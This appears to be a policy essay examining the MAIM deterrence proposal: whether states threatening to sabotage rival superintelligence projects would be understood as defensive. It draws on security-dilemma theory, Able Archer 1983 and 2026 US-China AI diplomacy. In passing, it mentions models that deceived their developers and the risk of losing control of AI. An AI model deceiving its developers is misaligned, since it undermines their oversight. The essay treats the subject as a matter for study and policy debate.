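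Those who make threats also seem to overestimate how well others understand their messages. Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong ran three experiments in which one player could pay to show determination to another. Determined players were more likely to pay, as theory predicts, but the players who saw them pay did not back down as the payers expected. Quek was studying signals of resolve. A signal of purely defensive intent is probably harder to read, because an aggressor would have just as much reason to make the same threat.

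### Provocation without misunderstanding

The target might resist even if it understood that the threatener had no hostile plan. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) examines why threats and violence so often make their victims more determined, when the prospect of greater losses ought to make them less so. Its explanation is that giving in to pressure damages a country's honour and its reputation for standing firm.

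In one experiment, an online sample of Americans read a story about a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea. Among those who read a version in which the Chinese attacked and an American died, 64 percent were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 40 percent of a control group.

That result alone doesn't show that honour is the cause, because an attack also reveals something about the attacker's intentions. Dafoe and colleagues therefore compared a near miss with a version in which the aircraft flew dangerously close and collided more or less by chance, killing the American pilot. Readers of the two stories had similar beliefs about Chinese intentions and military strength, but those who read about the collision wanted a tougher response and would accept higher economic costs. In another version, the pilot died in a storm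 on a routine patrol, with no rival involved, and readers became no more determined on any of the four measures.

The collision version of the experiment matters most for sabotage threats because it hardened opinion without making China's intentions look worse. A state that proved its good intentions while making a threat would therefore have solved only part of its problem. However, the collision involved a death, which is more provocative than a warning, and no participant read about a threat on its own. Dafoe and colleagues do cite past cases in which demands alone hardened opinion. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public responded with fury and calls for a stronger military.

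Evidence from China supports this. In a 2015 survey experiment by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, Chinese respondents judged a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. The leader could gain approval in several ways, such as by citing the cost of conflict to China's development or accepting United Nations mediation. Approval fell only when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), Dafoe, Liu and colleagues add that leaders who publicly denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A secret threat might avoid some of this pressure, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their readiness for sabotage widely known.

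### Able Archer

The best-known case of a government discovering that a rival might be afraid of it is the Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83, a five-day NATO exercise in November 1983. In the exercise, part of a yearly series, headquarters staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations were already tense. In March, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced plans for a missile defence. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. New American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the 'Security Dilemma'* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which measures that Reagan thought defensive looked aggressive to Moscow, which responded with measures of its own.

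Soviet intelligence had been searching since 1981 for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, Moscow sent its foreign stations an urgent message during the exercise that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness.

In May 1984, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that Moscow was using much of its talk of war to influence opinion at home and in the West. Jervis's argument would predict that the agencies would judge this way. In 1990, a board that advised the president on intelligence reviewed the evidence and took the possibility that Soviet leaders had feared war much more seriously. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have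 put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

Historians disagree about how close the danger was. Simon Miles, who used archives from the Soviet Union's allies, argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. Vojtech Mastny had also expressed doubts. Gordievsky himself said that KGB officers abroad passed on alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them, which is some reason for caution. Those who take the scare seriously point out that putting the air units on alert was an unusual response to a NATO exercise.

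Whatever Soviet leaders thought that November, Reagan had spent almost three years in office assuming they could see that America's intentions were good. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them no one in Washington intended one. He added, in some exasperation, that they had nothing anyone would want. In his memoirs, he admitted he had been surprised that many people at the top of the Soviet system really feared America. He had supposed that American conduct made its good intentions obvious.

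### Self-defence or coercion?

The debate over MAIM includes the same kind of disagreement. In a RAND Corporation commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and that a state threatening to sabotage it is trying to preserve some balance of power.

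A threat can be both coercive and an act of self-defense, since "coercive" describes what the threatener does and "self-defense" describes why. When President Kennedy put a naval blockade around Cuba in 1962, he was defending the United States, as he saw it, by coercing the Soviet Union. The reply may therefore justify the threat without answering the worry in the RAND commentary about how states would behave under it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the commentary's prediction that the two sides would watch each other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

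The target would see the threat as self-defence only if it agreed that it was bidding for dominance, or at least that a reasonable rival could think so. A state that is racing out of fear will probably accept neither.

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to the mistake that Jervis described when they discuss hardening. They write that if a rival ignores demands for talks and transparency and hardens its project despite milder sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Those conditions matter, since a state that refuses every offer does look worse than one that only hardens its project. But a security-seeking state that had just suffered sabotage would have good reason to protect what was left and to distrust inspectors sent by the saboteur. In terms of the earlier calculation, Hendrycks and Khoja are using something close to one in ten when the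 right figure might be seven in ten.

American strategists already recommend hardening for defensive reasons. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to disable it in a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict. They regard these measures as calming. But a Chinese official who viewed hardening the way Hendrycks and Khoja do could interpret the same measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

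Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they argue that the builder threatens others too, whatever its intentions. They think superintelligence might let the builder overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and they expect the risk of losing control of the AI to alarm even the builder's allies. Builders can also make the mistake Butterfield described. A government that races to superintelligence for protection may be as puzzled as a threatener to find that others fear it.

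They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect officials to accept sabotage as self-preservation once those officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Landau-Wells's results give this some support, since people understood a fear much better when they shared the belief behind it. If both governments thought that a race to superintelligence could be fatal, each might recognise that the other's threat came from fear. But according to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. An official who sees AI that way would struggle to understand why a rival was frightened enough to threaten an attack, and might well look for another motive.

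### Must a state make this mistake?

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd objects that the spiral model needlessly assumes that governments reason poorly. A rational security-seeking state knows that its rivals cannot be certain it is peaceful. It should therefore expect even a peaceful rival to take precautions, and should not be greatly alarmed by them. In the example of the buried datacenters, it would settle on 53 percent rather than 89.

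People can reason this way. Reagan eventually did, and Hendrycks and Khoja do when they write that American assurances about superintelligence would not comfort Russia, but they don't apply the same reasoning to a state that receives a threat. The experiments suggest that this lapse is common, though Kydd could fairly reply that surveys of citizens are weak evidence about governments that have studied each other for decades. If Miles is right about Able Archer, Soviet leaders understood a frightening exercise well enough not to panic.

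Still, good reasoning would not necessarily keep the peace. A government that estimates a 53 percent chance that its rival is greedy has avoided an error, but it may find that risk intolerable if it thinks a greedy rival with superintelligence could destroy it.

Many realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that intentions matter much. John Mearsheimer, the best-known of the more pessimistic realists, argues that states can never be certain what others intend, so they prepare for what others can do. On this view, states don't need to assume that good intentions are visible, because they don't rely on them. Other realists, such as Stephen Walt, are more hopeful. According to a summary from MIT, they think that states mostly want security and that some of the steps states take to get it, such as alliances against a stronger power, can ease the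 security dilemma.

On Mearsheimer's view, a target would prepare for the threatener's ability to wreck its datacenters, largely regardless of whether the threatener called its sabotage threat defensive. This is probably right about official statements, which are easy to make and which an aggressor would also make. But the view is too strong if it means that governments ignore motives. The United States worries much more about North Korea's nuclear warheads than about Britain's, although Britain has more. Governments form strong opinions about what their rivals want, and they seem to base these opinions largely on a rival's past conduct and on what it chooses to build.

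## Can an AGI program show whether a state is greedy or only insecure?

A program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, is poor evidence of whether a state is greedy or only insecure, because either kind of state would have reason to start one. A greedy state would want AGI for the power it might bring. A security-seeking state would want it because it fears facing a greedy state that has it, and both would want the economic growth. A state threatening sabotage would have to look for other behavior that differs between the two, and its threat may change that behavior.

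### Greed and fear in the same state

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, asked whether an adversary wants to expand for reasons other than safety and, separately, whether it feels insecure. He avoided the usual word "expansionist" because it covers both states that expand out of greed and states that expand out of fear. The deterrence model assumes that a greedy state feels secure, so, as Glaser complained, neither it nor the spiral model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure.

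A threat makes aggression look less worthwhile to an insecure greedy state, but it also makes the state more afraid, so the state may drop a plan it wanted for gain and keep one it wanted for safety. An AGI program could serve both purposes, so the net effect of threatening it is hard to predict. Glaser noted that a government facing an insecure greedy state may need the same policy as one that doesn't know which model applies, since both have to guard against provoking the rival and against emboldening it.

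Greed and fear can also reinforce each other. As Glaser points out, a state that is bad at examining its own beliefs may justify greedy actions as self-protection and then come to believe the justification. Or its greed may provoke other states into an alliance, which it takes as proof that it was in danger all along. In either case, a government could sincerely describe its AGI program as defensive, and even its private papers would not be enough to determine its motives.

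Glaser's 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*, gives more weight to circumstances. In a summary for GW Research (2011), a university magazine, he writes that a state should consider its own motives, its power, how easily it can defend itself and what it knows about its rival's motives. He concludes that an arms race can be a state's best option if not racing would be more dangerous, but he thinks states often get this wrong. He judges that Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s and the American build-up of multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s each made the state that chose it less secure. So a state that races to AGI may be greedy, but it may also be prudent or mistaken.

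### What a rational rival learns from a buildup

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, worked out what a rational state should conclude when its rival arms. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or security-seeking. Each gathers some private intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful. Neither knows the other's motives or how fearful the other is. A state can build up its forces in the first of two rounds and can attack in either. Striking first gives an advantage, without which two security-seeking states would have no reason to fight.

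In the version of the game that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security-seeking states both build, and only trusting security-seeking states hold back. A state that sees its rival build can therefore rule out that the rival is a trusting security seeker, and it reasonably becomes more suspicious, even if the rival built out of fear. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which a race or a war would be very damaging, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

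Holding back is a costly signal, meaning an action that a state with bad intentions would be reluctant to copy. Kydd argues that the concession has to be moderate, because a greedy state will readily make one that has no military value, while a security-seeking state won't risk one that leaves it defenceless. Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal has to disadvantage a dishonest state. Ideally it wouldn't disadvantage an honest state at all, but most of the reassuring gestures available to states leave honest ones more exposed too.

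Scholars disagree about how often a usable signal exists. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), the more pessimistic realists, such as Mearsheimer, expect even harmless states to end up competing, while their critics think a harmless state can always find a signal that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that sending it is too dangerous. Kydd later cited the end of the Cold War as a success. Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of often unilateral moves to withdraw Soviet power from Europe, and these eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers, because an expansionist leader would not have made them. But Gorbachev could give up a great deal of territory because nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear weapons could not rely on that protection.

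### Telling attack from defence

In 1978, Jervis described two conditions that largely determine how much a state can learn from a rival's preparations. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, and the other is whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence. He combined these conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
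|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even security-seeking states behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma exists, but states may still find policies that keep all of them safe. |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

He used nuclear missiles to show why appearances matter. A land-based missile can destroy an enemy's missiles in a surprise attack or its cities in retaliation, so buying more of them reveals little about a state's intentions. Missiles on submarines are of little use for destroying other submarines, so two states can build as many as they like without threatening each other's ability to retaliate. A state that doesn't want to attack can show it by doing little research on hunting submarines.

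AI has no obvious equivalent of the missile submarine. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help its owner repair them or exploit them. Jervis also observed that governments were more alarmed by a rival's new railway near a frontier if it had no commercial value, because then only a military purpose could explain it. Almost any datacenter has a commercial purpose, so a rival can rarely draw the same inference from one.

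In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, so a state can hide military work behind commercial work. They also argue that AI runs through so much of a country's economy and armed forces that inspectors thorough enough to detect cheating would learn other secrets. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's army, but Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors of advanced AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

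They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles without the crew quarters that help identify a warship.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can choose to partly reverse this. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they put missiles in hardened underground silos but kept space rockets above ground, so anyone could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a cartel of leading states and companies do something similar for AI by requiring military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on separate hardware or explain their decisions in a form that people can check.

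Watermarking might work for weapons, but it would help less with an intelligence recursion, the activity that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter. A recursion is research, and it could lead to new medicines or new weapons. A watermark on a drone's targeting software would not show what the datacenter that trained it will do next year. A greedy state could also mark only the weapons it was willing to admit to.

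It is less clear whether AGI would favour attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrents, which would put the world in the doubly dangerous case in Jervis's table. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts this. A state planning to disarm a nuclear rival could never test the plan in real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons will keep giving their owners much of the safety that a strong defence would.

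But that wouldn't necessarily reveal a state's motives. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, every state is encouraged to adopt defensive forces, so a state must make a large concession to show that it is harmless. He concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts that such conditions explain much. He argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing. AI fails Montgomery's first condition because its offensive and defensive uses look alike, so a threatener will have to judge its rival from weak evidence.

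### How a threat spoils the evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence could be. Suppose a threatener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy, and otherwise takes it to be insecure but not greedy. It then discovers that the rival has an AGI program. It expects a greedy state to build AGI with probability 0.95 and an insecure one with probability 0.90. The chance that the rival is greedy becomes

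(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 31 percent.

The threatener has learned almost nothing from the program. It now asks to inspect the rival's datacenters, and the rival refuses. The threatener expects a greedy state to refuse with probability 0.8, because it has more to hide, and an insecure state to refuse with probability 0.6, because it wants to protect commercial and military secrets. The refusal therefore raises the threatener's estimate of the probability that the rival is greedy to 38 percent.

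Now suppose the threatener had announced, before asking for inspections, that it might sabotage the program. An insecure state would have a new reason to refuse, because inspectors would learn what to sabotage. If its probability of refusing rises to 0.75, the same refusal raises the estimated probability that the state is greedy to only 33 percent.

| What the threatener observes | Probability if greedy | Probability if insecure | New estimate that the rival is greedy |
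|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI program | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Then a refusal, with no threat | 0.80 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Or a refusal after a sabotage threat | 0.80 | 0.75 | 33% |

The threat made the refusal less informative by giving a harmless state a good reason to behave like a guilty one. If the threatener overlooks this and goes on using 0.6, it will overestimate the danger, and the error will grow as it collects more evidence of the same kind. Three refusals, each counted as independent evidence, would take its estimate from 31 percent to 52 percent, when the correct figure is 35. (Real refusals are rarely independent, so both figures exaggerate how much it could learn.)

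A greedy state would also fear for its datacenters. If the threat raised its probability of refusing to 0.9, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that the state is greedy to 35 percent, still less than a refusal would without a threat. Consent would become more informative, lowering the estimate to 15 percent, compared with 18 percent without a threat. So a state that opens its datacenters to a government that has threatened to wreck them could reassure that government a good deal, but on these numbers only a quarter of insecure states would do it.

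None of these figures is an estimate of how Washington or Beijing thinks. The first pair matters as much as the second. If nuclear weapons made states feel safe enough that only half of insecure ones would build AGI, discovering a program would raise the estimated chance that a state is greedy from 30 to 45 percent. Anyone who believes that superintelligence will overturn the balance of power should therefore expect frightened states to seek it, and should learn less about a state's motives from discovering that it has a program. The commercial value of AI also makes a program weaker evidence of greed, since it gives even a contented state a reason to build.

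### Signals that a greedy state might imitate

If the threatener can learn so little from the program, it needs to look for conduct that would set back a greedy state more than an insecure one. *Sharing safety results* is the easiest to arrange. A government could tell its rivals how its models had deceived their developers, or which methods had made them easier to control. But even a greedy state might share such results, because it would not want a rival to lose control of a dangerous AI. It could also publish old or trivial findings and keep the useful ones. Results that showed how capable a state's best model was, or that helped others catch up, would be better evidence, but an insecure state might be afraid to release them.

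Limits on compute, the processing power that AI needs, come closer to the moderate sacrifice that Kydd had in mind. A state that accepts a tight limit gives up some of its chance to pull far ahead. A state that mainly wants to avoid being dominated can bear that loss if its rivals accept limits too, but the loss is a real sacrifice for a state that wants to dominate. A greedy state could pretend to make this sacrifice by agreeing to a ceiling higher than it needs, running undeclared datacenters, or finding methods that get more out of each chip. Catching these tricks requires inspection, which brings back the earlier difficulty for both sides.

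In the naval treaties of 1922, Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands west of Hawaii. Jervis thought this let Japan feel safe in its own waters while making attack harder for both sides. Warships are large and easy to count, so cheating was difficult. The arrangement still broke down in the 1930s as Japan expanded and left the treaties. Japan may have been sincere in 1922, but its agreement was little evidence of what later governments would do.

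*Restraint in deployment* could mean keeping AI out of certain weapons, or requiring people to approve each step of AI research so that a recursion never starts. Both would slow a greedy state down and leave it with less power. It could fake restraint by using its best models in secret, but it might not need to, since it could wait. Yoder points out that a rising state's cooperation today, while others can still punish it, may be weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't.

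A sabotage threat makes it even harder to tell a greedy state from an insecure one. If deterrence works, a greedy state that wanted to start a recursion holds back for fear of attack, so it looks just like a state that never wanted one. The threatener gets the restraint it demanded but can't tell how long it would last without the threat. This gives the threatener a reason to keep threatening, even though an insecure rival is waiting for the threat to end.

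Yoder adds that an observer often cannot tell why a rival is cooperating. A state that keeps AI out of its nuclear command might be showing general good will, or it might think AI is still too unreliable for the job. The observer would learn more if the state also gave up something valuable in the area its rivals fear most.

A threatener might do better to look for several such gestures over a long period than to wait for a decisive one. Karl Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious audience can nearly always find an action that fits its suspicions. He expects restraint to shift impressions less than one might hope. That seems right for rivals as wary of each other as China and the United States, though with AI they may not have the decades that the Cold War took to end.

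### Does the motive matter?

Trying to work out a state's motives might be pointless if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sole possession of superintelligence would endanger other states whatever the owner intended. Even leaders who had behaved well might develop new ambitions once nobody could resist them. On this view, a rival has nearly as much reason to stop the program if there is a 5 percent chance that the state is greedy as if there is a 95 percent chance.

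The argument is strong, but it addresses only how bad the outcome would be, not how to prevent it. A security-seeking state wants to avoid being at somebody else's mercy, so joint control of superintelligence, or limits that applied to everyone, could give it enough security. A greedy state wants the monopoly itself and would accept such an arrangement only under pressure or as cover for pursuing it. If the threatening state ignored this difference, it might threaten a state it could have bargained with, or bargain in good faith with one that was only stalling.

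The same argument applies to the threatener's own program, so a security-seeking rival would have good reason to ask what limits the threatener would accept.

A state that builds superintelligence may also not have it to itself for long. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones close together. They think a state with a temporary lead would be too unsure of how large the lead was, and how long it would last, to attempt anything dramatic. If so, a lead would be most dangerous in the hands of a greedy state, and motives would matter a great deal. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a monopoly might attack to prevent it.

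## How have the United States and China read each other's AI policies so far?

Nobody outside the two governments knows what their leaders privately think of each other's AI programs. The public evidence is mostly official statements, which each government writes partly for the other, and analysts' inferences from them. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), both governments promised in the autumn of 2026 to cooperate on AI safety, although each saw the other as the problem.

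### A lead as a form of defence

On 20 November 2026, a day after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained on television why the United States had to stay ahead in AI. He described the lead of American AI companies as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the theory behind MAIM, however, that lead would give China a reason to attack.

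Trump emphasizes winning the AI race. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). He softened a little after Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

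The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

American politicians who talk of dominance probably mean that American companies should make the best AI and sell it to everybody, not that the United States should use superintelligence to rule other countries. But a foreign government can't be sure of that. Under the MAIM proposal, a bid for dominance would trigger sabotage, and a Chinese official who took the Action Plan literally could conclude that the United States had announced such a bid.

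The Commerce Department put the policy into practice on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, by further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas datacenters where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. He added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

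Bessent had sounded more worried about a spiral ten days before that interview. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in New York in which he said the two countries had to work together to avoid misunderstandings, but also warned against illusions about their differences.

### What the governments wrote down and what they only said

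Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The written commitments on AI come from the Washington meeting. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Bessent's remarks in November went further than either government's text.

| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
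|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | In writing | In writing |
| A channel for AI incidents | In writing | In writing |
| Faster work on crisis communications between the two militaries | In writing | In writing, with an agreement to sign a memorandum |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent said that he expected it | No mention in Xinhua's reports |
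| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent described an agreement on television | No mention in Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting |

The American and Chinese versions of the September agreement use different terms, which could cause trouble. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them side by side. The American version, from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version uses "AI" in both places, as does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. According to Berkowitz, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

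Strategists reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, but the American government now uses it for AI in general. The difference matters because some people want to threaten attacks over superintelligence. If the United States ever warned China not to build superintelligence, Chinese officials would first have to find out which meaning was intended.

Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The first round of the dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first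 dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can warn each other about a faulty model, but they are less likely to know, or to admit, what their own countries' cyber forces have planted in the other side's datacenters.

The terms of the agreement on military AI are harder to establish, because the best-known version is one American official's recollection. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, then narrowed this in the same sentence to "major military actions". Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That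 statement covers AI in general, and Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. The Shenzhen understanding is less formal, though it covers more kinds of military action. Neither would rule out sabotage of an AI project, since a person can order a cyberattack or a missile strike.

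Some observers still thought the September results were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy.

### Chip controls as seen from Beijing

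Chinese leaders present their country as the responsible party on AI. The Manila Times' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi made the same point about human control in Washington in September, when Trump was dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China also regulates AI at home more strictly than the United States, but its rules deal mostly with content and data, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a model that could speed up AI research.

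Chinese officials describe the chip controls as an attempt to hold China down. When the Biden administration imposed the first sweeping controls in October 2022, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023, Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese officials and scholars commonly use the term "stranglehold" technology, from an expression for seizing someone by the neck, for a technology that foreigners can cut off.

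German leaders also complained of encirclement before 1914. Xi's use of the word shows how the Chinese state has taught its officials to interpret American technology policy. It doesn't prove that he is frightened, because the word is also useful to a leader who wants the public to blame foreigners for economic trouble. Chinese officials don't seem to have accepted the American explanation that the controls are meant to prevent a few dangerous military uses, and that explanation has become harder to defend as the controls have expanded.

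Beijing has distrusted even an American concession. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with U.S. export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

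In the same weeks, Chinese officials publicly raised the fear of sabotage. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The regulator may have wanted mainly to help Chinese chipmakers, which would benefit if customers distrusted Nvidia. Even so, a remote shutdown of Chinese datacenters is very close to the overt cyberattack on the MAIM ladder, and a Chinese agency warned of it though nobody in the American government had threatened it.

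Bessent saw the shortage of H200 orders as part of China's drive to build its own chips. It probably is, but fear of a remote off switch would also give China a reason to stop buying H200s.

The two governments disagree about conduct as well as motives. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China denies this, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). If the accusation is true, Washington is restricting chips partly to stop theft. A Chinese official who believes the denial needs another explanation for the restrictions, and the obvious one is containment.

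### Does Beijing expect an American lead to disempower it?

The MAIM argument assumes that China would fear an American superintelligence enough to attack it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this assumption more carefully than most. He reduces the argument to three claims and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he treats China as the country making the threat and the United States as the target.

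1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This would mean either that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. Delaney puts the chance that China will expect this at about 70 percent.
2. If China expects it, China will sabotage American AI projects badly enough to delay them by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
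3. If China does so, the United States will back down and not risk a third world war. He gives this about 60 percent too.

The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney says he is treating the claims as largely independent, but he doesn't need to. The second and third odds already assume that the earlier claims hold, so it is correct to multiply them. The harder problem is that the result is sensitive to all three odds, which are personal judgments. Someone who gave the first claim 30 percent and kept the other two would get 11 percent.

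Delaney believes the first claim mainly because a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. The leader could interfere with its rivals' projects, then build an economic advantage and finally a military one. He also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, and he thinks a transition lasting months or years would give Beijing time to notice the danger. But he doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. He adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough might take them by surprise, and China might recognize the danger too late to act.

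Mazarr reads the Chinese debate differently. He says Chinese experts expect a gradual contest for now, in which applying AI and spreading it through the economy matter as much as having the best model. They also expect open-source models, which anyone can download, to win China lasting influence abroad even if those models are less powerful. Chinese policy fits this description. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with targets of 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. This focus suggests that the government doesn't expect to lose everything if a rival builds superintelligence first.

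The Chinese government could still be afraid of an American breakthrough. It would have little reason to publish that fear, and it could want both wide adoption and a secret effort to catch up. Mazarr is also summarising other people's reports of what Chinese experts think, and the Politburo may think differently.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mazarr describes what Chinese experts believe now, while Delaney forecasts what China will come to believe. Delaney's first claim is also conditional. A Chinese official could agree that an American monopoly on superintelligence would be a disaster but not worry about it, because the official didn't expect one. China might copy each American advance soon after it was made, or steal the finished models. Delaney lists this fast-follower strategy among the reasons China might not resort to sabotage, but objects that China may lack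 the computing power to compete even with the same models.

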